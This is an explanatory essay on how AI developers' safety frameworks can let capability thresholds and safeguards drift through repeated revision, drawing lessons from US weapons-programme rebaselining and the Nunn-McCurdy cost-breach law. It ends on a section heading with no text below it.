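# Designing AI safety commitments that resist quiet rebaselining of thresholds

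## Safety thresholds, baselines and how slippage is hidden

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on severe risks from its models. In it, the company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon, and links them to safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as filters against misuse, monitoring of users, or security to stop thieves from copying and running the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The first framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks have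 capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or some other response, and that all twelve have provisions for updating the policy.

AI developers' safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. Lawmakers have since made some of them compulsory, but companies still write them and choose their own thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and describe the thresholds they use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers.

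### The parts of an if-then commitment

Frameworks are largely built from if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the pattern: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or even development until they are. In its example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A developer whose model can do this may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights.

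Real commitments are less tidy. For example, the commitment on biological and chemical weapons in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five parts scattered through the document.

A model reaches the capability threshold OpenAI labels High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is measured against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

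The test is a set of automated evaluations. They measure proxies, because nobody can give amateurs a model and a laboratory to see whether they produce a weapon. OpenAI's biological questions cover five stages, from ideation to release. The company fixes an "indicative threshold" for each automated evaluation beforehand, a score it treats as a sign that the model may have crossed the line. Slower studies with outside experts or laboratory work can check the scores, and the finding rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

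The safeguard has two parts, protection against misuse and security controls, each at what OpenAI calls the High standard. For misuse, the company can argue that users cannot extract the capability, that monitoring will catch anyone who does extract it, or that only trustworthy people have access. An appendix lists measures that might support each argument, though OpenAI cautions that the list is illustrative.

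The deadline is an event. Misuse safeguards must be ready before external deployment, while security controls are due earlier, during development.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can reject its advice or act without it. The board can reverse the decision.

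### Baselines and drift

Any of these parts can change from one edition to the next. Project managers have terms for such changes. Suppose a town council approves a new library, to open on 1 March 2025. That date is the original baseline, the first approved target, which is kept unchanged for comparison. In February, with the walls half built, the council approves a new date of 1 July. That date is now the current baseline, the latest approved target. Changing the current baseline in this way is called rebaselining. The builder misses the July date and is given until 1 November, then misses that and is given until 1 March 2026. The library opens on 15 March 2026.

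The builder is two weeks late against the current baseline, but a year and two weeks late against the original. Slippage means falling short of an earlier commitment, whether or not a later version excuses it, so the March 2025 miss still counts even though the council forgave it. Cumulative drift is the total change from the original baseline across all revisions. Here it is twelve months, but that total appears nowhere in the council's minutes because each set records only a four-month shift.

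Suppose the council also demands a public explanation for any delay of more than six months. If the delay is measured from the latest deadline, the builder can keep resetting the deadline and never have to explain. US weapons programmes avoided reporting cost overruns in much the same way until 2006, when Congress required them to compare costs with the original baseline as well.

Rebaselining can be honest. If a builder hits an old fuel tank while digging, or the council that hired the builder asks for another floor, setting a new completion date may be the only sensible choice. The plumber needs to know the current date, but anyone deciding whether to hire the same builder again also needs the original one.

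### How a threshold weakens while its wording stands

A slipped date can be measured by subtraction, but an AI commitment is harder to compare because it has five parts, most of them in words. A reader who compares only the threshold between editions will miss most of the ways the commitment can weaken.

OpenAI could leave its sentence about novices unchanged and still raise an indicative score from, say, 60 percent to 80 (the framework contains no such figures), so that a model that would once have prompted a closer look would pass. Testing with less effort has the same effect, because an ability may appear only after skilled prompting, further training or the addition of tools. For this reason, the Carnegie Endowment primer calls for experienced testers with time and resources, and OpenAI undertakes to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Testing can weaken without any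 amendment to the policy. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its own policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

A developer can weaken a safeguard without changing the threshold it is tied to. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard for its weapons threshold no longer had to hold against sophisticated insiders, but left the wording of the threshold unchanged. Anthropic's reason, given in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's refusals) than through theft. That may well be right, but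 someone who compared only the thresholds would not have known there was a change to evaluate.

Companies can also loosen deadlines. Changing "before external deployment" to "before general release", for example, could allow a large customer preview before the deadline. In 2024, after finishing one round of evaluations three days late, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, and said it wanted to avoid rushed testing. A company can also transfer the final decision from its board to an executive without changing anything else in the commitment.

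A small change in wording can also move the threshold itself. OpenAI measures "assistance" against the tools of 2021, which keeps the baseline fixed. If the company compared each model with current tools instead, that single edit would cause cumulative drift. The bar would rise every year as ordinary products improved, and each model could add only a little to its predecessor while the total help available to a novice grew a great deal.

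### Why a ban on revision would fail

Forbidding changes would be a poor cure, because companies wrote the early thresholds before the relevant capabilities existed. OpenAI recalls in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it published its first framework in December 2023, "well before models approached" their present capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment primer warned in 2024 that many of the tests and mitigations then in favour "could look ill-conceived after just another year or two" of learning.

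Some thresholds have turned out to be poorly chosen. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model was capable of autonomous replication, which roughly means copying itself to other machines and keeping itself running. A year later the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not warrant those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

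The threshold for automated AI research has had a different problem, which is that it was unclear what would count as crossing it. A February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. That could mean that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, and the second need not produce the first. In April, Anthropic settled on faster capabilities. In July, it considered a case in which progress is steady but would have slowed sharply without help from AI. It decided that this would not count, because the threshold was meant to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement. Anthropic concedes in the same entry that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July decision clarifies the rule but also excludes a case that a stricter reader might have counted as a crossing, so the same edit can be both a correction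 and a loosening.

A ban on amendments would also stop companies from tightening their commitments. Anthropic's first policy had no thresholds for AI research or for help to state weapons programmes, and the company added them in 2024 and 2025. A company that could never amend its promises would also have good reason to promise very little in the first place.

### One party in three roles

OpenAI's 2025 framework left the safeguards standard for its Critical level, the level above High, to be written later. It requires the company to halt further development at that level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model, and that it was pausing the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, Constantin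 (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite of the framework was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. An outsider cannot tell from this order of events whether OpenAI was adding a standard it had always meant to add or changing its rules to suit Astra.

The problem is that the same company writes the rule, judges whether it has complied, and amends the rule. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes recommendations and the leadership decides, both on model releases and on changes to the framework. Anthropic separates the roles somewhat further. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve those changes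 after consulting a separate body of trustees. Roughly once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its substantive judgments were right.

The arrangement has some merit, because the developer sees a model first and knows most about it. The Carnegie primer argues that voluntary commitments may be the fastest way to learn which tests and safeguards are practical, but it also predicts that no voluntary promise will hold a company back from a large commercial opportunity in the long run. A company learns most about a threshold when one of its models gets close to it, which is also when a strict reading does the company the most harm, perhaps by delaying a launch or losing a lead over a rival. An honest employee who argued for changing the threshold at that point might not know whether she was moved by what the company had learned or by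 what it stood to lose. Anthropic shows some awareness of this risk. It says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal on its public list of safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve" it.

Legal backing helps only partly. California requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so breaking a promise now carries legal risk, which could make a company more tempted to amend the promise first. The company also still interprets its own thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it maintains separately for Californian and European law, repeats the threshold about novices almost word for word and again leaves the decision on whether it has been met to "a holistic judgment".

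A better commitment therefore needs only to preserve the comparison with what the company first promised, while still allowing revision. A company may be right to abandon its original threshold, and it need not keep following a rule it has shown to be mistaken, but it has to keep the old rule visible and report how far it has moved from it. Anthropic already does some of this. It keeps past versions of its policy on its website and logs its changes, but the log compares each version with the one before. In May 2026 Anthropic listed redlines, documents showing every wording change between two versions, beside the smaller revisions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not beside the larger rewrites of 2024 and 2026. Anyone who wants to know how far the July 2026 policy has moved from the September 2023 one has to add up eight revisions by hand.

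## How weapons programmes reset their baselines and how the law responded

Until 2006, the US Department of Defense reported a weapons programme's cost growth mainly against its current baseline, so members of Congress had to calculate for themselves how far the cost had moved from the first estimate.

### Baselines, unit costs and reports

The rules apply to the most expensive weapons purchases, which US law calls major defense acquisition programs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), a programme counts as major if the Defense Department expects to spend more than $525 million on research and development, or about $3.1 billion on buying the weapon, in 2020 dollars. Between early technology work and production, the programme goes through three checkpoints, called milestones, where a designated official decides whether it may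 continue.

Before full development starts at Milestone B, the programme needs an approved baseline for its expected cost, schedule and performance. The U.S. Code's *Baseline Description* forbids the department to commit money to full development without one, unless an under secretary specifically allows it. The department must also prepare a baseline before production begins and another before production reaches its full rate. Some rebaselining is therefore normal, even for a programme that is on time and on budget.

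Congress pays most attention to the cost of each weapon, because a department that only had to keep to a total could do so by buying fewer weapons. The law uses two measures. Program acquisition unit cost is the total cost of development, procurement and any construction specific to the system, divided by the number of finished items. Procurement unit cost is only the procurement cost, divided by the number of items bought.

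Suppose a fighter costs $10 billion to develop, and the department plans to buy 200 at $100 million each. The procurement unit cost is $100 million, and the acquisition unit cost is $150 million because it includes a $50 million share of the development cost. If development runs $6 billion over, the acquisition unit cost rises by 20 percent to $180 million, while the procurement unit cost stays the same. If the department instead halves its order and the price per aircraft stays at $100 million, the acquisition unit cost rises by a third to $200 million, although there has been no overspending. Cases like the last one caused years of argument over what should count as cost growth.

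The department reported these figures to Congress in Selected Acquisition Reports, which it began compiling in 1967 and Congress made compulsory in 1975. Under the U.S. Code's *Selected Acquisition Reports*, the department had to send Congress a full report each year, soon after the President's budget. It also had to send a quarterly report on any programme whose unit cost had risen by 15 percent or whose schedule had slipped by six months. Reporting on a programme stopped once the department had received 90 percent of the weapons or spent 90 percent of the money.

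### A limit measured from a moving point

In 1981, after large overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile, Senator Sam Nunn proposed requiring the Defense Department to tell Congress when a weapon's unit cost grew too much. The Senate agreed by 94 votes to 0, but the rule covered only one year. In 1982, Nunn and Representative David McCurdy got a permanent version through Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* counts nine amendments to that version by 2016.

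The act contained two breach triggers, which are preset conditions that oblige someone to report, review or stop. When unit cost grew by more than 15 percent, the department had to notify Congress and explain why. When it grew by more than 25 percent, the department also had to provide a certification, signed by a named official, that the programme met four conditions for continuing: the weapon was essential to national security, no cheaper alternative would do, the new estimate was reasonable, and the programme's managers could control its cost. If these documents were late, the department could not commit more money to the programme.

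McCurdy explained that the sponsors were relying on the prospect of a bad reaction from Congress, the White House budget office or the public to force senior officials to ask whether a weapon was still worth its new price. They did not mean the act itself to manage programmes. Senator John Tower, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, compared the reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

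Another weakness of the act was the starting point from which it measured cost growth. In 1982 this was the programme's first Selected Acquisition Report or the annual report for the previous fiscal year, whichever was later. For any programme more than a year or so old, that meant last year's figure, so a weapon whose unit cost grew by 14 percent every year would never have reached the limit. In 1994 Congress switched to the approved programme baseline and excluded inflation from the calculation. This was firmer because the baseline did not update automatically each year, but the department could still approve a new one.

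The department rebaselined programmes when requirements changed, when a programme entered a new phase, when managers restructured it, and when cost or schedule had slipped past certain limits. One of its internal limits for cost growth was 10 percent, below the 15 percent at which it had to notify Congress. Each new baseline reset measured growth to zero.

A hypothetical weapon has an original unit cost of 100. The cost rises by 14 percent, the department approves a new baseline at the higher figure, and this happens three more times.

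| Increase | Unit cost | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 114.00 | 14% | 14.00% |
| Second | 129.96 | 14% | 29.96% |
| Third | 148.15 | 14% | 48.15% |
| Fourth | 168.90 | 14% | 68.90% |

The weapon now costs over two-thirds more than the figure Congress was first given, though no single step has raised the cost by as much as 15 percent. The rules of the time allowed the steps to continue. After ten of them the unit cost would be 371, and the department would still not have had to report a breach.

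### What the auditors found in 2005

The Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, how rebaselining affected the information the subcommittee received. For *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), GAO reviewed more than 650 Selected Acquisition Reports from 1996 to 2003 and interviewed the officials responsible for them. It excluded performance targets because most were classified, so the study could not show whether programmes had also lowered those targets.

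Of the 81 programmes the department reported on in 2003, 49 had been rebaselined more than once. The F/A-22 Raptor fighter, begun in 1992, had been rebaselined 14 times, more than once a year. For several programmes, GAO compared the cost change the department reported with the change since the original baseline. The figures are for procurement unit cost, adjusted for inflation.

| Programme | Reported: change since latest baseline | Not reported: change since original baseline |
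|---|---|---|
| F/A-22 fighter | −0.3% in 4 months | +72% in 143 months |
| H-1 helicopter upgrades | −1% in 20 months | +102% in 87 months |
| V-22 tilt-rotor aircraft | +6% in 20 months | +132% in 212 months |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | −4% in 87 months | +126% in 254 months |
| Javelin anti-tank missile | +4% in 34 months | +208% in 174 months |

GAO picked these programmes as illustrations, so they do not show what was typical. Not all the growth in the right-hand column is an overrun, because unit cost also rises when the department orders fewer weapons or adds capabilities. The AMRAAM missile had kept the same baseline for more than seven years and had come in slightly under it. Its managers at the end of that period could fairly say they had controlled costs, but a reader who saw only their figure would not have known that the missile cost more than twice the original estimate.

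The reports contained one cumulative figure, but it included inflation, which could hide real growth. The acquisition unit cost of the F/A-18E/F fighter appeared almost unchanged, going from $94.6 million to $94.9 million. In constant 2005 dollars, it had risen 37 percent, from $70.2 million to $96.0 million. The first estimate had probably allowed for much more inflation than the later one, and that difference offset the real growth.

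Resets also obscured how much a programme's costs had changed from one budget to the next. Congress votes money every year, but the department did not report the change in a programme's unit cost since its previous request. The Stryker armoured vehicle showed unit cost growth of 1.3 percent in the two months since its new baseline, but 21 percent over the full year.

GAO also found that the department had reduced the cost growth it reported without waiting for a baseline reset. Since February 1995 it had made "programmatic adjustments", which excluded from its breach calculations any growth it attributed to smaller orders or added capabilities. In 2002 the planned order for the Comanche helicopter fell from 1,213 to 650, and its acquisition unit cost rose 62 percent, from $31.3 million to $50.6 million. The department attributed 44 percentage points of that rise to the smaller order and reported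 a breach of 18 percent, below the 25 percent that would have required certification. Without such adjustments, 25 programmes would have reported breaches between 2001 and 2003 instead of 17, and 19 would have needed certification instead of 10.

The department had a reasonable case for the exclusions, since a manager cannot be blamed for an order that somebody else cut. But Congress had asked for unit cost to learn what its money was buying, and a helicopter still cost $50.6 million, whoever was to blame. The reports for most of the affected programmes did not disclose the adjustments, so readers could not reverse them.

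No law or policy required the department to announce a new baseline, and Congress usually learned of one from the next annual report. New baselines for the nine programmes reset between April 2003 and April 2004 took six months on average to appear in a report. The department gave the DD(X) destroyer a new baseline in April 2002 but did not report it until a year later, after Congress had passed the next defence budget. About half of the reports were classified, generally because of a single section out of eighteen, so congressional staff without clearances could not see the ordinary cost and schedule figures.

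GAO accepted that a new baseline "serves an important management control purpose" when the old goals are out of reach. It did not accuse the department of breaking the law, and at the department's request it reworded passages that might have read as an accusation. It did not investigate whether officials had timed new baselines to avoid a breach. It recommended that the department report each programme's latest unit cost against three figures, all in constant dollars: the first full estimate, the current baseline (or the previous one, if it had just changed) and the figure in the last budget request. It also recommended that the department disclose its adjustments, tell Congress when it approved a new baseline, and separate the classified material from the rest. The department agreed with all four recommendations, but said only that it could notify Congress of new baselines if Congress asked.

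### A second baseline

Congress went further than GAO had suggested and made the original baseline part of the breach test in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2006, which took effect on 6 January 2006. Under the August 2025 text of the U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions*, a programme is in significant breach when either of its unit costs is at least 15 percent over the current baseline or at least 30 percent over the original. A critical breach begins at 25 percent over the current baseline or 50 percent over the original. In the example of four resets, the second increase would fall 0.04 percentage points short of a significant breach, the third would be a significant breach, and the fourth would be a critical one.

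The limits on the original baseline are looser, which leaves room for honest revision. If a programme has never changed its baseline, the two baselines are the same and the 15 percent limit is reached first. This is still true after a small reset. If the department raises the current baseline from 100 to 110, a significant breach begins at 126.5, before the cost reaches 130. The original baseline becomes the tighter test for a significant breach only when resets have raised the current baseline by more than about 13 percent, and for a critical breach only when they have raised it by more than 20 percent. A programme can therefore make a single modest correction without the original baseline becoming the tighter test, but repeated corrections use up a fixed allowance.

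The new rules changed reporting immediately. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department reclassified 11 programmes as having significant breaches, though none had been in breach under the old rules. Congress could now see more breaches, but it did not necessarily pay less.

The law also protects the original baseline from revision. The department can treat a revised estimate as the original only if unit cost has grown past the limit for a critical breach, and it must notify Congress of any revision, with reasons, in the next Selected Acquisition Report. Current baselines have weaker protection, mostly from the department's own policy. By 2016 that policy barred revisions made to avoid a breach. It allowed other revisions at milestones, after a breach, after a major restructuring with full funding, or when a programme had changed so much that its current baseline was impractical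 to achieve. A determined manager could probably justify many revisions on the last of these grounds, which is one reason to have a second baseline that the manager cannot change.

### Programmes already past the limit

Congress wrote a transition rule for programmes that were already far above their original baselines. If a programme's unit cost was more than 50 percent over its original baseline on 6 January 2006, the law treated its current baseline as the original one.

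Suppose the first estimate for a weapon was 100, its current baseline on that day was 170 and its actual cost was 172. Measured from 100, the weapon was in critical breach. Under the transition rule its original baseline became 170, so its cost was only about 1% over, and it would not reach a critical breach until 212.5, or 255 if the department kept resetting the current baseline. But Congress still required every later Selected Acquisition Report on the weapon to show the 100, beside the 170 and any later revision.

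The transition rule applied to both the F-22A (which GAO called the F/A-22) and the Global Hawk surveillance drone. *Resetting the Baseline*, a short Air & Space Forces Magazine item on the department's reports after the change, said that both were more than 50 percent above their original baselines but that neither was in breach for that reason. The Global Hawk was still in breach because it had also gone more than 25 percent over its current baseline, a test the transition rule did not affect.

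Oddly, the rule gave new baselines to the programmes whose costs had grown most. The F-22A qualified, but the Joint Strike Fighter did not because it was only between 30 and 50 percent over its original baseline. The practical argument for the rule was that every programme past 50 percent would otherwise have needed a certification at once, perhaps over growth that had happened a decade earlier under other managers, and the department would have had to produce a batch of them together. The rule is easier to defend because it applied only to programmes that were past 50 percent on one fixed date, and it kept their first estimates in the reports.

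### After a critical breach

A significant breach leads to a notification and a report. The notification must cover 17 items, including the reasons for the increase, the steps taken to control it, and the names of the military and civilian staff responsible.

A critical breach sets off a longer process, which Congress toughened in the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009. Members were concerned that programmes with chronic overruns were continuing and that nobody was telling them why costs had grown. Under the U.S. Code's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold*, the Secretary of Defense must first determine the root cause of the growth, then assess the cost of finishing the programme as planned, the cost of finishing it with reasonable changes to its requirements, the rough cost of the alternatives, and how much money other programmes would have to give up.

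Under the rules in force since 2009, the Secretary "shall terminate" the programme unless he sends Congress a certification within 60 days of the date when the Selected Acquisition Report on the breach is due. Under the older rules, a department that missed its deadline lost access to money until it sent the papers. The Secretary must now certify updated versions of the four conditions from 1982 and a fifth, that the programme matters more than the ones that will lose money to pay for it. With the certification he must send the root-cause analysis, the cost assessment, the basis for each finding and supporting documents.

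The 2009 reform also changed who judges the new cost estimate. Previously the Secretary could certify that it was reasonable. Now the Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, who runs an analysis office outside the programme, must have found it reasonable. This is as close as the breach section comes to requiring an independent cost estimate, and the director is independent only of the programme, not of the Secretary. The office can still find a breach more serious than the department first reported. In September 2010 the department told Congress that a programme for destroying chemical weapons had a significant breach. Ashton Carter, then the under secretary for acquisition, asked the office to review the breach, and the office concluded that it was critical.

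If a programme is certified, the Secretary must still restructure it to address the root cause, withdraw its most recent milestone approval, and in most cases withhold new contracts until it regains that approval. Officials outside the programme review it at least every six months until a year after the new approval. The Sentinel missile, which is to replace the Minuteman III in US silos, is a current example. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) reports that an under secretary rescinded its Milestone B approval and the related baselines because of a Nunn-McCurdy breach.

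In 1983 the certification had to come within 97 days of the end of the quarter in which a critical breach occurred. By 2016 the limit had grown to 195 days, or 225 for a quarter when the report had to wait for the President's budget.

Congress has also returned to the problem of smaller orders and chosen a different answer from the department's 1995 policy. The Small Diameter Bomb shows why an answer was needed. The department cut its planned purchase from 24,000 bombs to 12,600, and the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the fixed development costs were now spread over about half as many bombs, so the acquisition unit cost rose by 17 percent, which put the programme in significant breach. The department counted and reported the increase, which its 1995 policy would have removed from the calculation.

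An exception dating from the fiscal 2012 act lets a programme with a critical breach of this kind keep its milestone approval and skip the extra reviews. The conditions, now in the U.S. Code's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold*, are narrow. An official must determine in writing that without the smaller order the unit cost would have stayed within 5 percent of the current baseline and 10 percent of the original. The official must also find that the department did not cut the order because of rising costs, delays or trouble meeting requirements. The Secretary must conclude that the usual steps would cost more than they are worth, and Congress gets copies of both determinations. The root-cause analysis and the certification still apply. An innocent explanation thus softens the consequences of a breach without changing the number that Congress sees, which is better than first subtracting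 the cost growth that has an innocent explanation.

However, the department may adopt a new original baseline once unit cost has passed the critical limit, so a programme that continues after a critical breach can start again with no recorded growth under either test. If the department then kept resetting the current baseline, unit cost could rise by almost another 30 percent before the second test showed a significant breach, and by almost 50 percent before it showed a critical one. The first critical breach will at least have forced a public decision about the programme, but anyone who wants to know the total growth since the beginning also needs the first estimate.

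### The statute in 2026

Recent defence authorisation acts have made minor changes to the system. The act of December 2024 extended it to highly secret programmes, which the ordinary definition of a major programme excludes. It directed the department to issue guidance requiring cost growth reports to the defence committees whenever such a programme passes one of the usual limits. Each report must list the programme's milestone dates under the original baseline, the current baseline and the current estimate, so that it shows delays as well as cost growth.

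The act of December 2025 kept the root-cause analysis, the presumption of termination and the five-part certification, but removed the Secretary's duty to consult the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a body of senior officers that reviews what the armed services ask for. The Secretary also used to certify that nothing cheaper would provide acceptable capability "to meet the joint military requirement", and the act deleted the quoted words. That arguably gives him more freedom to decide what is acceptable, and comparing the percentages alone would not reveal the change. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) went to the armed services committees, which were considering the next bill.

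A bigger change concerns the annual Selected Acquisition Reports. A 2013 amendment required each report to give a programme's original baseline, any revised original and the current baseline, with an analysis of the risks in each, but it covered all major programmes only from December 2019. That same year, Congress set the reports to end after fiscal 2021, and in 2021 it postponed the end to fiscal 2023. It also told the department to build a replacement reporting system.

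The 60 days for a certification still run from the due date of a Selected Acquisition Report, although the requirements of the section governing those reports ended with fiscal 2023. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service still described the reports as a legal duty, and the Sentinel case shows that the department still acts on critical breaches. But the requirements that ended included the duty to show a programme's first estimate every year, whether or not the programme was in breach.

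## Whether breach rules controlled cost growth

There is good evidence that the 2006 rule showed Congress overruns that resets had hidden, but very little that it made overruns smaller. The main studies cannot separate the rule's effect from those of budgets, other reforms and the mix of weapons on order.

### Breach counts

GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counted 74 breaches between 1997 and 2009, involving 47 of the 134 major programmes of that period. GAO used Defense Department records and removed duplicates, because a programme in significant breach reports the breach again every year until it gets a new baseline. The Congressional Research Service continued the count with a list that the department released in June 2015.

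| Period | Breaches | Of which critical | Breaches per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2004 | 30 | 18 | 3.8 |
| 2005–2006 | 27 | 11 | 13.5 |
| 2007–2010 | 25 | 15 | 6.3 |
| 2011 to mid-2015 | 12 | 9 | under 3 |

The jump appears in 2005, before the rule took effect, because the department applied the new limits to its December 2005 reports, which it did not release until April 2006. Of the 17 breaches in those reports, 13 were against the original baseline.

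The resets had hidden even more growth than that jump shows. Gansler, Lucyshyn and Spiers (2010), in *The Effect of the Nunn–McCurdy Amendment*, a University of Maryland study, found that 40 of the 85 programmes then running had grown enough to breach the new limits. The department did not report 25 of them as breaches because the transition rule had given them new baselines, although they were more than 50 percent over their original ones.

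The original baseline mattered less in the next few years. GAO listed only 6 of the 17 breaches from 2007 to 2009 against it. One likely reason is that the first reports had already disclosed older cost growth, and the transition rule had reset the baselines of the worst cases. The department also tightened its policy on resets in 2008, so later resets may have hidden less growth.

The number of breaches depends on how candidly officials estimate costs, as well as on the costs themselves. There were 11 breaches in 2001, nine of them critical, after none in 2000. The department told GAO that several of these came from a change of management philosophy under the new administration, which budgeted for programmes at higher, independent estimates. Those breaches reflected more candid estimates rather than a sudden rise in what the weapons would cost.

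Breaches later became rarer. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported 24 in the ten years from 2012, or 2.4 a year, compared with about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997. In a 2016 study, the Service had listed several possible reasons for the decline, including tight budgets, better cost estimates, fewer new programmes, the cancellation of troubled ones and unusually stable leadership in the acquisition office. It added that few analysts credited the Nunn-McCurdy Act.

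### Certification and cancellation

The department certifies most programmes that reach a critical breach. For the 39 critical breaches between 1997 and 2009, GAO named two programmes that the department declined to certify: a Navy missile defence system, cancelled in 2001, and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, cancelled in 2008. Five other programmes that had breached ended, including the VH-71 presidential helicopter, but GAO could not tell whether the breaches were the reason.

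The presumption of termination that Congress added in 2009 does not seem to have made much difference. By 2016 the Congressional Research Service had identified two programmes that had ended after a critical breach since then, the VH-71 and a family of vehicle-mounted radios.

Certified programmes also did not always stay within their new limits. Of the 47 programmes in GAO's count, 18 breached more than once, and SBIRS High, a system of early-warning satellites, breached four times. These programmes might have done worse without a review, but a signed certification that management "is adequate to manage and control" unit cost did not reliably predict that costs would stay under control.

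Part of the trouble is that many breaches come late. Nearly 40 percent of those GAO studied came after the decision to begin production, when there is less left to restructure, and from 2007 to 2015 the share was more than half. By the time of that decision, the department has spent the development money and the armed forces are expecting the weapon, so cancelling it saves less and disappoints more people than it would have earlier.

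### Cost growth across five decades

The most thorough study to look directly at whether weapons' costs came closer to their estimates is McNicol's (2018) *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that works for the government. He compared the unit cost each programme promised at Milestone B with the final figure, adjusting for inflation and changes in the quantity ordered. He then tested whether the worst overruns clustered in particular policy eras between fiscal 1964 and fiscal 2009, allowing for how long each programme ran and how tight budgets were.

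In 1969 David Packard, then deputy secretary of defense, required more work to prove a weapon's technology before full development and discouraged fixed-price contracts for developing it. Average growth in unit cost then fell from about 74 percent to 37 percent, chiefly because far fewer programmes had extreme overruns. Policy changes from 1980 to 2009, including the original Nunn-McCurdy Act, brought no further statistically significant reduction.

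In an earlier paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, McNicol and Linda Wu had also found no significant link between policy eras and growth in unit cost, but they did find substantially higher growth when funding was tight. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, cited the paper at a congressional hearing, according to Breaking Defense's *Acquisition Reforms Don't Cut Costs Kendall Cites Study* (2015).

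These results are weak evidence about the effect of the 2006 rule. McNicol's study period ends three years after the rule, and his statistics cover only programmes completed by 2016, which excludes most weapons developed entirely under it. He also compares eras, and many things changed between them at once. A test of this kind could easily miss a modest effect from one amendment.

His breakdown of the causes of cost growth is more useful here. He studied 45 programmes that passed Milestone B between fiscal 1987 and 2002, whose unit costs grew by 37 percent on average. Using the department's classification of causes, he estimated that about 12 percentage points came from decisions to change what the weapon could do, about 21 from unrealistic baselines, and only about 4 from bad management and outside events after Milestone B.

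If that is right, close supervision after the baseline is set can prevent only a small part of the growth. A breach rule would do more good by scaring officials into setting an honest baseline, which is one of the things Congress said it wanted in 2006. But an honest baseline lowers measured growth without making the weapon cheaper. Suppose a missile will cost $150 million whatever anyone does. An estimate of $100 million leads to a critical breach, while one of $145 million leads to no breach. Congress is much better off with the second estimate, because it can decide at the start whether the missile is worth buying.

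Some evidence suggests improvement. The Pentagon's *Performance of Defense Acquisition System 2015* (2015) found that the median two-year change in a programme's total funding needs had been near zero since 2009. It suggested that Better Buying Power, the department's cost-control initiative, might be starting to work. But some programmes in the same data still had large overruns, and the median reveals little about these programmes, which are the ones that breach.

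Gansler and colleagues were more doubtful in the Maryland study. They judged that the act had no apparent effect on results before 2006, and that it was too early to tell whether the amendment had. They used public data on programmes from 1998 to 2008 and a statistical test suited to small samples. Breaches were much more likely in programmes worth more than $7.95 billion and in those where the department blamed its original estimates. These patterns help predict which programmes will breach, but they cannot show what the programmes would have cost under another rule.

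The two case studies point in opposite directions. The threat of a breach did not bring SBIRS High's costs under control, whereas managers of the Virginia-class submarine, which GAO lists with two breaches, made substantial savings. Breach counts leave out programmes whose managers cut costs in time, which a defender of the act could reasonably call its best results. They also leave out programmes that successfully evade the rule.

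### The Sentinel missile

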